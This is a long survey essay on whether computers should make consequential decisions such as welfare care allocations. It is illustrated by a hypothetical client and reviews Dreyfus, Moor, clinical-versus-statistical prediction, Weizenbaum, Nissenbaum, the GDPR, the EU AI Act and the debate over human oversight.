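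Wang and colleagues reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 examples and examined eight closely. The eight include programs that help decide whom to release before trial, which families to investigate for child maltreatment and which students to offer extra help. The researchers raise seven objections.

The first is that a correct prediction may not lead to a good decision. A college may know that a student is likely to drop out without knowing whether tutoring, money or a different course would keep him there. The decision can also change the outcome. A court that sets higher bail because it expects a defendant to reoffend may make reoffending more likely. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), a large group that includes the earlier paper's four authors, also start from the fact that many automated decision systems are designed to solve prediction problems.

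Developers often can't measure what they care about, so they predict something else. ImpactPro, a program for choosing patients for extra medical care, predicted health costs as a stand-in for health needs. People with poor access to care can be very ill but cost little, so the program could underestimate their needs.

The data may also come from places unlike those where the tool is used. The Public Safety Assessment, which courts use to score defendants before trial, drew on 1.5 million cases from 300 US jurisdictions. In some places that adopted it, violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common as in those cases, so its thresholds led courts to detain too many people.

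The objection closest to Dreyfus's is that nobody can predict social outcomes accurately, with or without machine learning. Wang and colleagues give the example of a program that Epic, a health software company, sold to hospitals to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic claimed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. AUC is the probability that the program scores a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis above one who doesn't, so guessing would give 0.5. In 2021 independent researchers measured an AUC of 0.63.

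The remaining three objections concern what happens around the prediction:

- A system can satisfy a statistical test of fairness and still perpetuate old inequalities between groups.
- If an agency gives people a proper way to contest decisions, it has to spend much of the staff time that the software was supposed to save.
- People may change their behavior to suit the score. A proposed score for allocating kidneys by expected years of life after a transplant would have given patients a reason to neglect their kidneys, since those whose kidneys failed younger would rank higher.

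Wang and colleagues want people to treat each such system as illegitimate by default, until its developer shows how it avoids these flaws. In the published version (2024), they argue that the practice fails "on its own terms", meaning that it falls short of the accuracy, fairness and efficiency its sellers promise.

These objections are a strong case against the claims in the sales brochures, but they give less support to human forecasters. A judge who refuses bail is also predicting, often from a hunch she can't test, and her prediction can also bring about what she feared. Epic's result also doesn't show that sepsis is unpredictable, since a better program might predict it more accurately. The objections are strongest when a decision doesn't need a forecast. Mrs Alder needs help with bathing now, and an agency can find that out by asking her.

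### What language models change

Defenders of automation can reply that most of this argument is about old technology. Dreyfus attacked programs whose authors wrote the rules and listed the facts. Models that learn from data don't need written rules, and a language model can read Mrs Alder's whole file, including the note about the gas.

The reply is right about most of Dreyfus's forecasts. He argued that the field was near its limit because it had failed to produce a chess champion, prove any interesting theorems or translate languages. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997. In July 2025 Google DeepMind reported that a version of its Gemini model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, working from the official wording and writing its proofs in ordinary language. Dreyfus also sorted intelligent activities into four areas. He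 put riddles, open-ended problems and translation that depends on context in the last area and listed the kinds of program available for them as "None", but language models now do all three.

Dreyfus's claim about bodies has fared worst. He wrote that a machine able to use natural language would need a body to be at home in the world, but language models use language without one. He had limited his conclusion to techniques conceivable at the time and had not ruled out a computer that learned as a child does. He seems not to have expected to need these qualifications, and he reissued the book in 1992 as *What Computers Still Can't Do*.

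So the difficulty of judging relevance is no longer a good reason to keep computers away from a written file. A language model can connect the death of the jockey's mother with the race, but only if somebody has put it in the file. Mrs Alder's file mentions the gas only because an assessor stood in her kitchen and thought it worth recording. A language model could interview her by telephone and ask sensible follow-up questions, but she may not know that she leaves the gas on. An agency that replaces the visit with an online form will lose such facts, even if its software interprets the form well.

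Dreyfus also argued that a fact is relevant only in light of some purpose, and this point still holds. The gas matters a great deal if the agency wants to keep Mrs Alder safe, and less if it mainly wants to stay within budget. Somebody has to choose between those aims, and a model that reads perfectly can still serve the wrong one. Giving ImpactPro longer medical records would not have fixed it, because it would still have used them to predict costs.

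### Prejudice and inconsistency

A second reply is that human discretion allows prejudice and inconsistency, even where people notice more than computers do. An assessor who is free to consider the gas may also be influenced by Mrs Alder's accent. Dreyfus thought that what stands out to people depends on their concerns, and a prejudiced person's concerns make the wrong things stand out. Even two fair-minded assessors may grant the same woman different hours. A fixed table leaves out both the gas and the accent, and it always gives the same result for the same case.

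This is an advantage for written rules, but less clearly for scoring models, because they can learn the prejudice, as the British medical school's program did. A designer's error also affects everyone, whereas a prejudiced assessor harms only the people on her own list. However, an auditor can run a formula on 1,000 invented applicants, change only their sex or place of birth, and see how the scores change. It is much harder to test an assessor that way.

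An agency could try to keep the benefit of discretion while limiting the harm by letting assessors raise the computed hours, with written reasons, but never lower them. Mrs Alder would then get her 14 hours. A prejudiced assessor could still do harm by raising hours only for people she liked, and if the budget is fixed, those hours have to be taken from other people.

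## The view that the better decision-maker should decide, human or machine

An agency that can't choose between Mrs Alder's assessor and its formula could find out which of them makes better decisions. The philosopher Moor (1979), in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, recommended doing this for computer decisions in general. He thought that Weizenbaum and Dreyfus had claimed to know too much about what computers could never do well. He was equally unimpressed by the researchers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had announced in 1958 that machines would soon handle the full range of human problems. He wrote that for most kinds of decision, nobody knew whether computers would ever match people, and only evidence could answer the question.

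### Testing a computer's competence

Moor first argued that computers can make decisions, using Arthur Samuel's checkers program as his example. The program looked a few moves ahead, scored the resulting positions with a formula and adjusted the formula's weights as it played more games. It eventually beat a champion. It compared its options before picking one, which Moor considered enough to count as making a decision. Any authority it had would have to come from people, as an elected president's does.

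How an agency should test a program depends on the decision. Dreyfus's bet on a horse race has what Moor called clear standards, because the horse either wins or doesn't. A bettor who keeps picking winners doesn't have to explain his choices. Grading has fuzzy standards, and since nobody can count how many of a professor's grades were correct, a reviewer has to look at the professor's reasons. Moor thought a computer could pass a review of its reasons too. MYCIN, the Stanford antibiotics program, could show a doctor which rules had led to its advice, and in a preliminary evaluation experts accepted its advice in 75 percent of cases.

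Moor gave the same answer to Weizenbaum's claim that computers would always decide on unacceptable bases. He thought Weizenbaum had confused a lack of information with a lack of competence. A doctor can treat people whose culture she doesn't share, and a computer that never has an infection may still be able to work out how to treat one. If a computer judge gave outstanding reasons for its rulings, people could assess them as they assess a human judge's reasons.

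An agency can ignore a system's reasons if it has a clear record of the system's right and wrong decisions, but Moor needed the reasons for cases in which there is no such record. His answer works better for MYCIN, whose explanations consisted of the rules it had used, than for a language model, whose stated reasons may not be the real ones.

He was equally unwilling to trust a computer without evidence. In one of his examples, a company spokesman announces that a computer has decided to lay off 20 percent of the staff, when it has only identified the 20 percent with the least seniority.

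### Three rules Moor rejected and a limit he kept

Even a competent computer may be the wrong one to decide, so Moor considered three general rules for keeping decisions from computers and rejected them all. One would keep computers away from any decision that people want to make. Most people would hate to have a computer tell them which shoe to put on first. But Moor thought that if a computer's diagnoses saved many more lives than doctors' did, saving those lives would matter more than anyone's wish to decide. Another rule would keep computers away from decisions that people make better. Moor's counterexamples were tedious factory work and long space flights, where slightly worse decisions may be acceptable if they spare people the boredom or danger.

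The rule he found most reasonable was that people should always be able to override a computer. He asked readers to suppose that computers driving cars caused far fewer deaths than human drivers did, and that accidents rose sharply whenever people took over. In that case, it would be better to remove the override.

Moor's cases are good counterexamples to the word "never", but they are less useful as advice to a government because Moor stipulates how well the computer performs. An agency that tends to overestimate its software might do less harm by keeping an override everywhere than by deciding case by case where to remove it.

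The one limit Moor kept was that computers should never decide what people's basic goals and values are, or which of them come first. People judge every other decision by these goals and values, so if a computer changed them, people would have nothing left to judge the change by. He also thought that people remain responsible after they hand over a decision, since "one cannot sue a computer". They have to keep asking what the computer is competent to do, how this has been shown, and why it should decide instead of a person. He worried that economic pressure would discourage them from asking.

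Johnson (2025), in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, replies that the limit is impossible to keep, because values are intertwined with the decisions computers make. Mrs Alder's case makes this plausible. Her agency's formula took off 2.4 hours because she had a daughter nearby, which in effect settles how much care families owe their parents, though no official decided that. Moor could say that the agency's basic goal, keeping frail people safe at home, still came from people. But he had also reserved priorities among goals for people, and a weight in a formula is often such a priority. To respect his limit, officials would have to examine the weights, or at least their results, as well as choose the aim.

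### Clinical and statistical prediction

Since the 1920s, psychologists and sociologists had been collecting the kind of evidence Moor wanted. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, compared two ways of combining facts about a person. In clinical prediction, a professional thinks the facts over and reaches a conclusion, while in statistical prediction a formula or table combines them. Both methods can use any kind of fact, so a formula can include a nurse's note that a patient is "withdrawn" as well as a test score.

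Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduces Meehl's account of a typical study. A clerk predicted the grades of 162 first-year students from their high-school rank and an aptitude score. Experienced counselors had the same two numbers, plus further tests, an eight-page form and an interview with each student, but they did not predict the grades any better. The clerk's predictions had correlations of 0.45 with the men's actual grades and 0.70 with the women's, compared with 0.35 and 0.69 for the counselors. (A correlation of 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship, and 0 would be none.)

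Meehl found 16 to 20 studies comparing statistical predictions with professionals' predictions, depending on how strictly he chose the studies. In all but one, the statistical predictions were about as good or better. He warned that nearly all of these studies were about predicting success in training, return to crime or recovery from severe mental illness, and that readers knew too little about how skilled the professionals were.

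Much more evidence had accumulated by the mid-1990s. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) describes an analysis of 136 studies, on subjects ranging from medical diagnosis to business failure. The formula was clearly more accurate in 64 studies, the professionals were clearly more accurate in 8, and the two were about equal in the other 64. A clear difference meant a gap about as large as that between 60 and 50 percent correct. The professionals usually had more information than the formula, so a lack of information can't explain why they did worse. Grove and Meehl would generally favor the formula when the two are about equally accurate, because formulas cost less. That is reasonable if only accuracy and cost matter.

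Mrs Alder's gas still looks like a good reason to overrule a formula. In a similar example from Meehl, a formula gives a professor an 84 percent chance of going to the movies on Friday. If the professor has just broken his leg and is in a hip cast, anyone who knows this should ignore the formula. Grove and Meehl reply that professionals see such exceptions where there are none. When a professional agrees with the formula, the two are equally accurate. If professionals were usually right when they overruled it, they would be more accurate overall, and in these studies they rarely are.

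Grove and Meehl admit that this argument proves less than it seems to. Professionals also depart from the formula because they weigh the same facts differently from one day to the next, and those mistakes could hide a smaller number of justified departures. Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had separated the mistakes from the justified departures. They advise overruling a formula only in clear-cut cases. The gas arguably qualifies, unlike a feeling that Mrs Alder "seems like a coper", because the assessor can see the stove and needs no psychological theory to know that escaping gas is dangerous.

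### Equal weights

The formula doesn't even have to be very good. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, distinguished proper from improper linear models. A proper model's weights fit past cases as closely as possible, like those in the formula for Mrs Alder's hours. In an improper model, someone sets the weights another way, such as by making them all equal.

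Dawes asked how a graduate school should compare an applicant who has an exam score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3 with one who has 680 and 3.7. The two scales are so different that adding the numbers would be meaningless. The school can first turn each number into a standard score,

*z* = (*x* − *m*) / *s*

where *x* is the applicant's result, *m* is the average of all applicants and *s* is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the results spread around that average. Suppose that the averages are 650 for the exam, 3.5 for grades and 3 for letters of recommendation, which a professor rates from 1 to 5. The standard deviations are 50, 0.2 and 1. Dawes's applicants can be Ann and Bill, with an invented third, Carol.

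| Applicant | Exam (*z*) | Grades (*z*) | Letters (*z*) | Sum of *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 750 (+2.0) | 3.3 (−1.0) | 3 (0.0) | +1.0 |
| Bill | 680 (+0.6) | 3.7 (+1.0) | 4 (+1.0) | +2.6 |
| Carol | 700 (+1.0) | 3.6 (+0.5) | 2 (−1.0) | +0.5 |

Bill comes first, then Ann, then Carol. The raw totals would have put Bill last, because the exam's large numbers would have outweighed everything else. If the school counts the exam twice, the sums become 3.0 for Ann, 3.2 for Bill and 1.5 for Carol, and the order doesn't change. Dawes found that such stability is common as long as every item counts in the right direction. Even if two measures *X* and *Y* are unrelated, *X* + 2*Y* and 2*X* + *Y* have a correlation of 0.80.

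At the University of Oregon, where Dawes taught psychology, equally weighted scores had a correlation of 0.48 with the ratings that professors later gave 111 graduate students. With fitted weights, the correlation was only 0.38 when he tested them on students they had not been fitted to, because weights fitted to a small sample partly reflect chance patterns in it. The admissions committee's ratings had a correlation of 0.19, although he could compare them for only 23 of the students.

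Dawes thought that people were good at choosing what information to look for but bad at combining it. In a study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, doctors examined biopsies, noted their features and rated the overall severity of the disease. The severity ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula combining the features the doctors had noted did.

The weights still matter to Ann. If the school gives the exam triple weight, she beats Bill 5.0 to 3.8. Whether it should depends on what the school wants from its students, and someone has to decide that before a statistician can help.

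Dawes's example of a Denver dispute over police bullets shows how hard it can be to keep that decision separate. Policymakers named the qualities that mattered, such as the chance of stopping an attacker and the risk to bystanders, and ballistics experts rated each bullet. This is roughly the division of labor that Moor wanted. But the policymakers couldn't agree on the weights, so the researchers proposed equal ones and found a bullet that was more effective and less likely to injure than the one in use, which the city council accepted. Dawes points out that any weighting would have picked one of the same eight bullets. But the choice among those eight depended on priorities that the policymakers had failed to agree on, which supports Johnson's objection.

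### Noise

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein (2021), in *Noise*, gave a name to the inconsistency that Meehl and Dawes had found. Bias is the average error in a set of judgments. Noise is the variation among judgments of the same case that ought to be identical. For judgments that have a true answer, the two combine in a simple way:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose officials at an agency decide how many hours of care to grant, and the right number for one file is 10. One official grants 8 hours and another grants 14. Their errors are −2 and +4, so the mean squared error is (4 + 16) / 2 = 10. Their average grant is 11, which is a bias of 1 hour. Each official is 3 hours away from that average, so the noise is 3. The mean squared error is the sum of the squared bias and the squared noise, 1² + 3² = 10. If training removed the bias and left the officials just as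 far apart, the mean squared error would fall only to 9. If both officials granted 11 hours, it would fall to 1.

An agency can measure noise without knowing the right answer by giving the same files to several officials. Kahneman and his co-authors did this at an insurance company and found that the median difference between underwriters' prices for the same case was 55 percent, while executives had expected about 10 percent.

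A fixed formula has no noise, which is its main advantage over officials and language models, but it can still do worse than people. A formula that always granted 14 hours to applicants who needed 10 would have a squared error of 16, and comparing its answers with one another would not reveal the mistake. Squared error is also the same for 4 hours too few as for 4 hours too many, although Mrs Alder's daughter might consider too few worse and the agency's treasurer might consider too many worse.

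### The defense in public law

Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, has defended government automation on similar grounds. In *Regulating by Robot* (2017), he and David Lehr argue that US agencies can use machine learning under existing public law. When Congress delegates power to an agency, it has to give the agency a principle to guide how that power is used. A program needs an exact goal before it can learn, so in their view the officials who set that goal still control the policy.

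They also use the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case about a man whose disability benefits the government had stopped without first holding a hearing. The Court weighed what the person stood to lose, the risk of a mistake and how much extra procedure would reduce it, and the government's interests, including cost. If an agency's software makes fewer mistakes than its officials do, the agency can cite this test in its defense. But the argument is about the risk of error across many cases and does not include an explanation of any one claimant's result.

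In *Algorithm vs. Algorithm* (2022), Coglianese and Alicia Lai argue that critics compare computers with an idealized official. Real officials get tired, forget things and have prejudices, and nobody can inspect their brains either. Coglianese and Lai want agencies to automate only after checking, case by case, that the task suits machine learning and that the program would improve on current practice. Wang and colleagues would accept much of that checklist and differ mainly in their starting point. They presume that a predictive system is illegitimate, whereas Coglianese and Lai give current practice no such advantage.

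### The cost of refusing a better system

If a program makes better decisions than officials do, refusing to use it also harms people. Suppose officials decide 10,000 care applications a year and get 800 wrong, while a program would get 500 wrong. Of the 500 applicants the program would get wrong, 200 would have received the right decision from an official, and they can fairly complain that the switch hurt them. But if the agency keeps its officials, 500 other people receive a wrong decision that the program would have got right, and they have the same complaint. They are easy to overlook because they will probably never find out that the program would have decided their case correctly.

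Dawes thought that refusing to use a better formula was "cheating the people we serve". Grove and Meehl answer the charge that formulas are dehumanizing by arguing that a professional who prefers a less accurate method because it feels warmer is using the patient for his own emotional comfort. This is a strong reply to a psychologist who dislikes equations, but a weaker one to a patient who says she would rather have a person decide, since her preference is part of her own good.

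The calculation about the 10,000 applicants also assumes that someone can say which decisions were wrong, so defenders of this view need an agreed measure of a good decision. A bank can wait to see whether a borrower repays, but no later event will show how many hours of care Mrs Alder should have had. If the agency treats its officials' past decisions as correct, a program that copies their prejudices will score well. Dawes recommended equal weights even where no measure exists, for example when a school wants students who will flourish in their profession 20 years later. That may be sensible, but without a measure the school can't show that the formula beats the committee.

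To make the comparison fair, both sides must also decide the same cases, including the hard ones, and the results should cover people the present system turns away. The Oregon study followed only students the university had admitted, so it couldn't show how the rejected applicants would have done. The agency should also test the arrangement it intends to use. If it plans to stop home visits to save money, it should test the program without the assessors' notes.

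Finally, the program's mistakes must be no harder to correct than the officials'. Suppose half of the officials' 800 wrong decisions are obvious enough for a supervisor to reverse on appeal, which leaves 400 people with the wrong amount of care. If applicants can't work out what the program did, and appeals correct only a tenth of its 500 mistakes, 450 people are left with the wrong amount of care, even though the program made fewer mistakes than the officials.

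## The view that a person must decide and answer for the decision

An official can correct a program's mistake on appeal only if she can find out how the program reached its result and has the power to change that result. Some people therefore accept computers as advisers but want a person to make each important decision and answer for it, even when the computer is more accurate. The starting point for this view was "Incomprehensible Programs", a chapter of Joseph Weizenbaum's *Computer Power and Human Reason*.

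### Programs that nobody understands

Weizenbaum (1972) had published the core of the argument in *On the Impact of the Computer on Society*, four years before the book. He wrote that teams of programmers build very large programs over many years, adding whatever techniques make them work. By the time an organization relies on such a program, most of the original programmers have left or moved to other work, and nobody who remains understands the whole program. His examples were military, such as the programs that selected targets in Vietnam.

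Weizenbaum argued that an organization relying on a program that nobody fully understands makes decisions by rules that nobody can state. It can't change those rules, because anyone who alters part of the program without understanding the rest is likely to break it. By then, too many people depend on the program for the organization to give it up. Weizenbaum also quoted Norbert Wiener's warning that machines work so fast that people may understand them only long after they have finished their task, when criticism is useless.

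When Weizenbaum's father ended arguments by saying "it is written", Weizenbaum could still read the text, imagine its author and disagree with him. A program that many people have patched together has no author in this sense, so someone who objects to its results has no one to argue with and no theory to dispute. Weizenbaum wrote that policy makers think they are still making policy, but that "responsibility has altogether evaporated".

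This could mean that officials no longer feel responsible, that outsiders can't find out who is responsible, or that nobody is responsible. Weizenbaum's argument supports only the first two. A general who bombs a village because a program selected it has still decided to follow the program, and his failure to understand it is another reason to blame him. Weizenbaum seems to have agreed, because later in the essay he wrote that computer scientists are responsible for their actions like everyone else.

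He made an exception for two large programs, Mathlab, which did applied mathematics, and Dendral, which did chemistry, because both rested on explicit theories. Unless there was a programming error, someone who thought Mathlab had given a wrong answer was disagreeing with a particular piece of mathematics. *The Limits of Computation* quotes his later remark that even huge systems are comprehensible if they are "models of very robust theories". Rosenberg and Weizenbaum argued in *Incomprehensible Computer Systems*, a report written at MIT in 1980, that the less people understand a system, the more they have to take its results on faith.

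Mrs Alder's points table passes Weizenbaum's test because her daughter can dispute a rule that somebody wrote. A language model fails it more completely than the Pentagon's programs did, because nobody wrote its rules. But his claim that such systems can't be changed no longer holds. Developers regularly retrain language models without understanding them in detail, though they have difficulty knowing what else changes when they do.

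### Buchanan's remedy

Bruce Buchanan helped write Dendral, the program Weizenbaum praised, and he thought other programs could also become understandable. In his 1976 review, Buchanan agreed that most programs were hard to understand and that managers had given up some of their responsibility to technology. He compared these managers to the doctors whom Weizenbaum had accused of merely passing on the drug companies' products. A competent doctor learns what a drug can and can't do before prescribing it, and Buchanan expected managers to do the same with programs.

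As a remedy, Buchanan proposed that the program show its reasoning all the way from the description of the problem to the solution, and answer questions about its assumptions and methods. He thought the manager should understand the basis for the result and be able and willing to override it. He wanted researchers to work out how a program could give a manager enough information that "he can accept responsibility for its output".

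Suppose Mrs Alder's agency followed this advice. The program shows the assessor that Mrs Alder would have scored above the cut-off if her daughter did not live nearby. The assessor knows that the daughter works nights and has a bad back, so she overrides the result, grants 14 hours and writes down why. Without the explanation, the assessor would not have known that the result depended on the daughter, and if she couldn't override it, she would have been in the same position as the Australian official who approves a funding level that he can't change.

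An agency can more easily give an assessor the power to override a program than make her willing to use it. If her supervisor treats every override as a mistake, or allows her four minutes a case, she will probably learn to agree with the program.

The remedy also assumes that the explanation is true. If a language model's stated reasons aren't the real ones, a manager who relies on them will feel able to take responsibility without having good grounds to.

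### The slide attributed to IBM

The best-known statement of this view is that "a computer can never be held accountable" and must therefore never make a management decision. It appears on a page supposedly from a 1979 IBM training course.

The page's origin is uncertain. According to *A computer can never be held accountable* (Willison, 2025), someone found it among their father's work papers, and a flood later destroyed it. Jonty Wareing, who corresponded with IBM's archivists, reported that they couldn't find a copy and that branch offices often produced material that never reached the archives. The image seems to have first appeared online in February 2017. The page may well be genuine, but nobody can confirm its date or author, so it is poor evidence of what IBM taught in the 1970s.

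The argument works only if whoever makes a decision must also answer for it, but organizations often separate the two. A minister answers to parliament for the decisions of thousands of officials she has never met, and a hospital pays compensation for a nurse's mistake. An agency could likewise automate its decisions and name a director to answer for all of them. Anyone who wants to rule this out has to show that this separation fails when a computer makes the decisions, or that people are owed a human decision-maker for some other reason.

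### From the 1973 American report to the GDPR

In the 1970s, the United States mainly tried to make organizations answer for their records, while France restricted the decisions themselves. The American approach came from *Records, Computers, and the Rights of Citizens* (1973), a report by an advisory committee to the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare. The committee proposed banning secret systems of personal records. It said people should be able to see and correct their records and to stop an organization from using them for a new purpose without consent. Organizations should make sure the data were reliable enough for their intended use. They should also name one person with immediate responsibility for each automated system, though the committee did not ask for a person to make each decision.

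The Privacy Act of 1974 turned much of this into law for federal agencies, and it remains in force. In 1988 Congress added a protection for people whom an agency identifies by matching sets of computer records. Before cutting their benefits, the agency generally has to verify the information independently, notify them and give them time to contest it. This helps people whose records are wrong, but not those who object to the rule being applied to an accurate record.

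Article 2 of France's data law of January 1978 covered decisions that involve an assessment of human behavior. Courts could not base such a decision on automated processing that produced a profile of the person or their personality, so a judge couldn't consult the profile even as advice. Private companies and public agencies, such as welfare offices, could use a profile, but not as the only basis for the decision. Article 3 gave people the right to know and challenge the reasoning behind automated processing used against them.

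The ban for courts remains in Article 47 of the current law. The French parliament relaxed the rule for public agencies in 2018. Agencies may now fully automate some decisions about individuals, provided that they don't use sensitive data and can explain to each person, in detail and in terms they can understand, how the processing worked in their case. The Constitutional Council accepted this on the condition that an agency doesn't rely solely on an algorithm that revises its own rules without the agency's control and approval, which addresses Weizenbaum's worry.

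The European Union adopted a version of the French rule in 1995, and it is now Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. People have a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards authorizes it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Where an organization relies on the contract or on consent, the person can at least demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

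The obvious way around Article 22 is to have a person sign the decision, so that it is no longer "solely" automated. Zuiderveen Borgesius warns that officials may rubber-stamp a computer's result for lack of time, context or skill, or follow its advice to limit their own responsibility. In guidance meant to close this gap, European data protection regulators count human involvement only if it is more than a token gesture and comes from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

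In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the bank made the decision. Had the court agreed, the applicant would have had no one to ask for an explanation, since the bank could not explain the score and SCHUFA would not have had to. After the ruling, whether a decision counts as automated depends less on who signed it than on how far the score determined the outcome.

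In February 2025 the same court ruled on what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court said the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, clear enough to show which personal data had been used and how. A complex formula would not meet this requirement, but telling the customer how different data would have changed the result might. If the company claims the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

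This is close to the explanation Buchanan wanted, but it goes to the person the decision affects instead of the manager. Mrs Alder would learn that without her daughter she would have received 14 hours. She would then know what to complain about, although the explanation would not make the rule fair.

### The AI Act and the looser rules that followed

The EU's AI Act instead regulates the product. Article 14 covers systems that the law classes as high-risk, including many used for school admissions, credit and public benefits. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organization that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence,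 training and authority.

Together, the two articles come close to specifying Buchanan's remedy. But they do not require a person to make every decision, and no design requirement can make an overseer willing to disagree.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that came into force six days earlier postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as benefits and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices. Until those dates, Article 14 does not bind hospitals and agencies.

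Britain has loosened its rules on automated decisions. It kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with rules that took effect in February 2026. An organization may now make most significant decisions by computer alone if it tells people about them and lets them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Decisions based on sensitive data such as health records remain tightly restricted, which would still protect Mrs Alder. The Act also treats a decision as fully automated unless a person was meaningfully involved, a test that EU regulators had set out only in guidance.

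The European Commission proposed a similar change of emphasis in November 2025. Its draft would turn Article 22 from a right not to be subject to automated decisions into a list of conditions under which organizations may make them. A company could also treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if an employee could have made it. This proposal is separate from the law that postponed Article 14. Article 22 will keep its current wording unless the European Parliament and the member states adopt the change.

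Under both reforms, a human increasingly gets involved after the decision, when the person affected asks. This is cheaper, and it may be enough for someone refused a phone contract. But a frail woman given too few hours of care has to know that she can ask for a human review, find the energy to ask, and manage on 7 hours in the meantime.

### Why nobody answers

A law can put a person in the process without making anyone answer for the result. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum examined how people avoid answering in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* sets out the four barriers she identified:

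- **Many hands.** Ordinarily, people blame someone whose faulty act caused the harm. With software, the programmer makes the mistake and the user's action causes the harm, so neither fits the description. Programmers also reuse old code in systems its authors never imagined.
- **Bugs.** Everyone expects software to contain errors, so people excuse them as normal.
- **The computer as scapegoat.** The computer is closest to the harm and does work that a responsible person used to do, which makes it easy to blame.
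- **Ownership without liability.** Companies claim the rights of owners over their software but do not accept responsibility for what it does.

Nissenbaum's main example was the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that gave massive overdoses to six hospital patients between 1985 and 1987, several of whom died. The manufacturer had reused software from older machines but removed the hardware that would have blocked an overdose. Operators couldn't interpret the machine's error messages and had learned to ignore them. A trained operator was at the controls each time but had no way to know what the machine was doing, so having a person there did very little to protect patients, although it did provide someone to blame.

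Nissenbaum wanted clear standards for building software, so that investigators could tell negligence from an innocent mistake. She also favored strict liability, under which a producer pays for the harm even if nobody proves it was careless. But she kept accountability separate from compensation, since a company can pay a victim without finding out what went wrong. She thought people should assume somebody is accountable until a careful inquiry shows otherwise.

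None of these remedies requires a person to make each decision. A proposal by the researchers Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn, also described in the encyclopedia, comes closer. They preferred systems that recommend an action and leave a person free to reject it, partly because systems that act alone encourage the illusion that the computer is responsible. This psychological argument could fail if people who only receive recommendations blame the computer anyway.

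Danielle Citron, an American law professor, applied similar concerns to government in *Technological Due Process* (2008). In US law, due process generally entitles people to notice and a hearing before the government takes away their benefits. Citron argued that automation had weakened both. One of her examples was Colorado's benefits system, where programmers had put in more than 900 incorrect rules, including one that denied health coverage to women with breast cancer based on income limits that no law authorized. The programmers had in effect made new policy without the public comment that agencies normally have to invite.

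Citron thought that having an official sign off would not have solved this, because officials tend to trust the computer. She wanted systems to record which rules and facts led to each decision, so that the claimant could learn the reason and a hearing officer could check it. Hearing officers who relied on a computer's result would have to explain in detail why they did. She also wanted agencies to publish and test their code, and not to automate policies that call for discretion.

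Having an expert examine a program may be far too expensive to justify under the Supreme Court's *Mathews* test if only one woman's benefits are at stake. Citron answered that if the examination uncovers a bad rule, everyone to whom the agency applies that rule gains. The more people an automated system affects, the stronger the case for spending more on each challenge. This argument works well for fixed rules, which are the same for everyone, but is weaker for a language model whose mistakes vary from case to case.

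### The non-delegable core

Citron's remedies would let a well-documented program make many decisions by itself. Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, argue that governments should never hand over certain decisions to a program, however well documented it is. What they call the non-delegable core consists of decisions that involve fundamental rights, coercive power, irreversible consequences, or moral judgment that nobody can fully specify in advance. For these, they argue, a person has to be present "in the act of deciding", and it is not enough to supervise from a distance or review the results afterward.

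Engin and colleagues point out that their reasoning differs from Weizenbaum's. He thought computers lacked something that good decisions need, while they leave open how good a computer's decisions might be. They distinguish answerability from accountability. Engineers can make a program answerable by logging its outputs and inspecting its logic, but accountability needs someone who bears responsibility and whom others can sanction, remove or overrule. Authority in a democracy also has to be traceable from the official through the minister and parliament to the voters, and a decision made by a program can't be traced to anyone in this way.

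They expect this to become harder as computers improve, and they call the problem the accountability-capability paradox. The better a system performs, the less an official can meaningfully question it, and the stronger the pressure to defer to it. Invented figures can show why. Suppose each case has a right and a wrong answer, an official working alone gets 800 of 1,000 cases right, and her mistakes are unrelated to the program's.

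| Program's accuracy | Cases where only the program is right | Cases where only the official is right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 160 | 160 |
| 95% | 190 | 40 |
| 99% | 198 | 8 |

When the official and the program are equally accurate, the official is right in half of their disagreements. When the program is 99 percent accurate, she is right in 8 out of 206. If she can't tell which 8, she will do best by always accepting the program's decision, and her review will then correct none of its errors.

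James Moor would have let the program decide at that point. Engin and colleagues conclude that institutions have to preserve human authority, because better technology can't remove the pressure. They cite Australia's Robodebt scheme, which raised unlawful debts after officials gradually dropped human review. They also admit that a government fails the public if it declines to use a capable system that would clearly improve people's lives. This makes their position more reasonable but harder to apply, because they don't say how many extra mistakes a government should accept to keep a person in charge.

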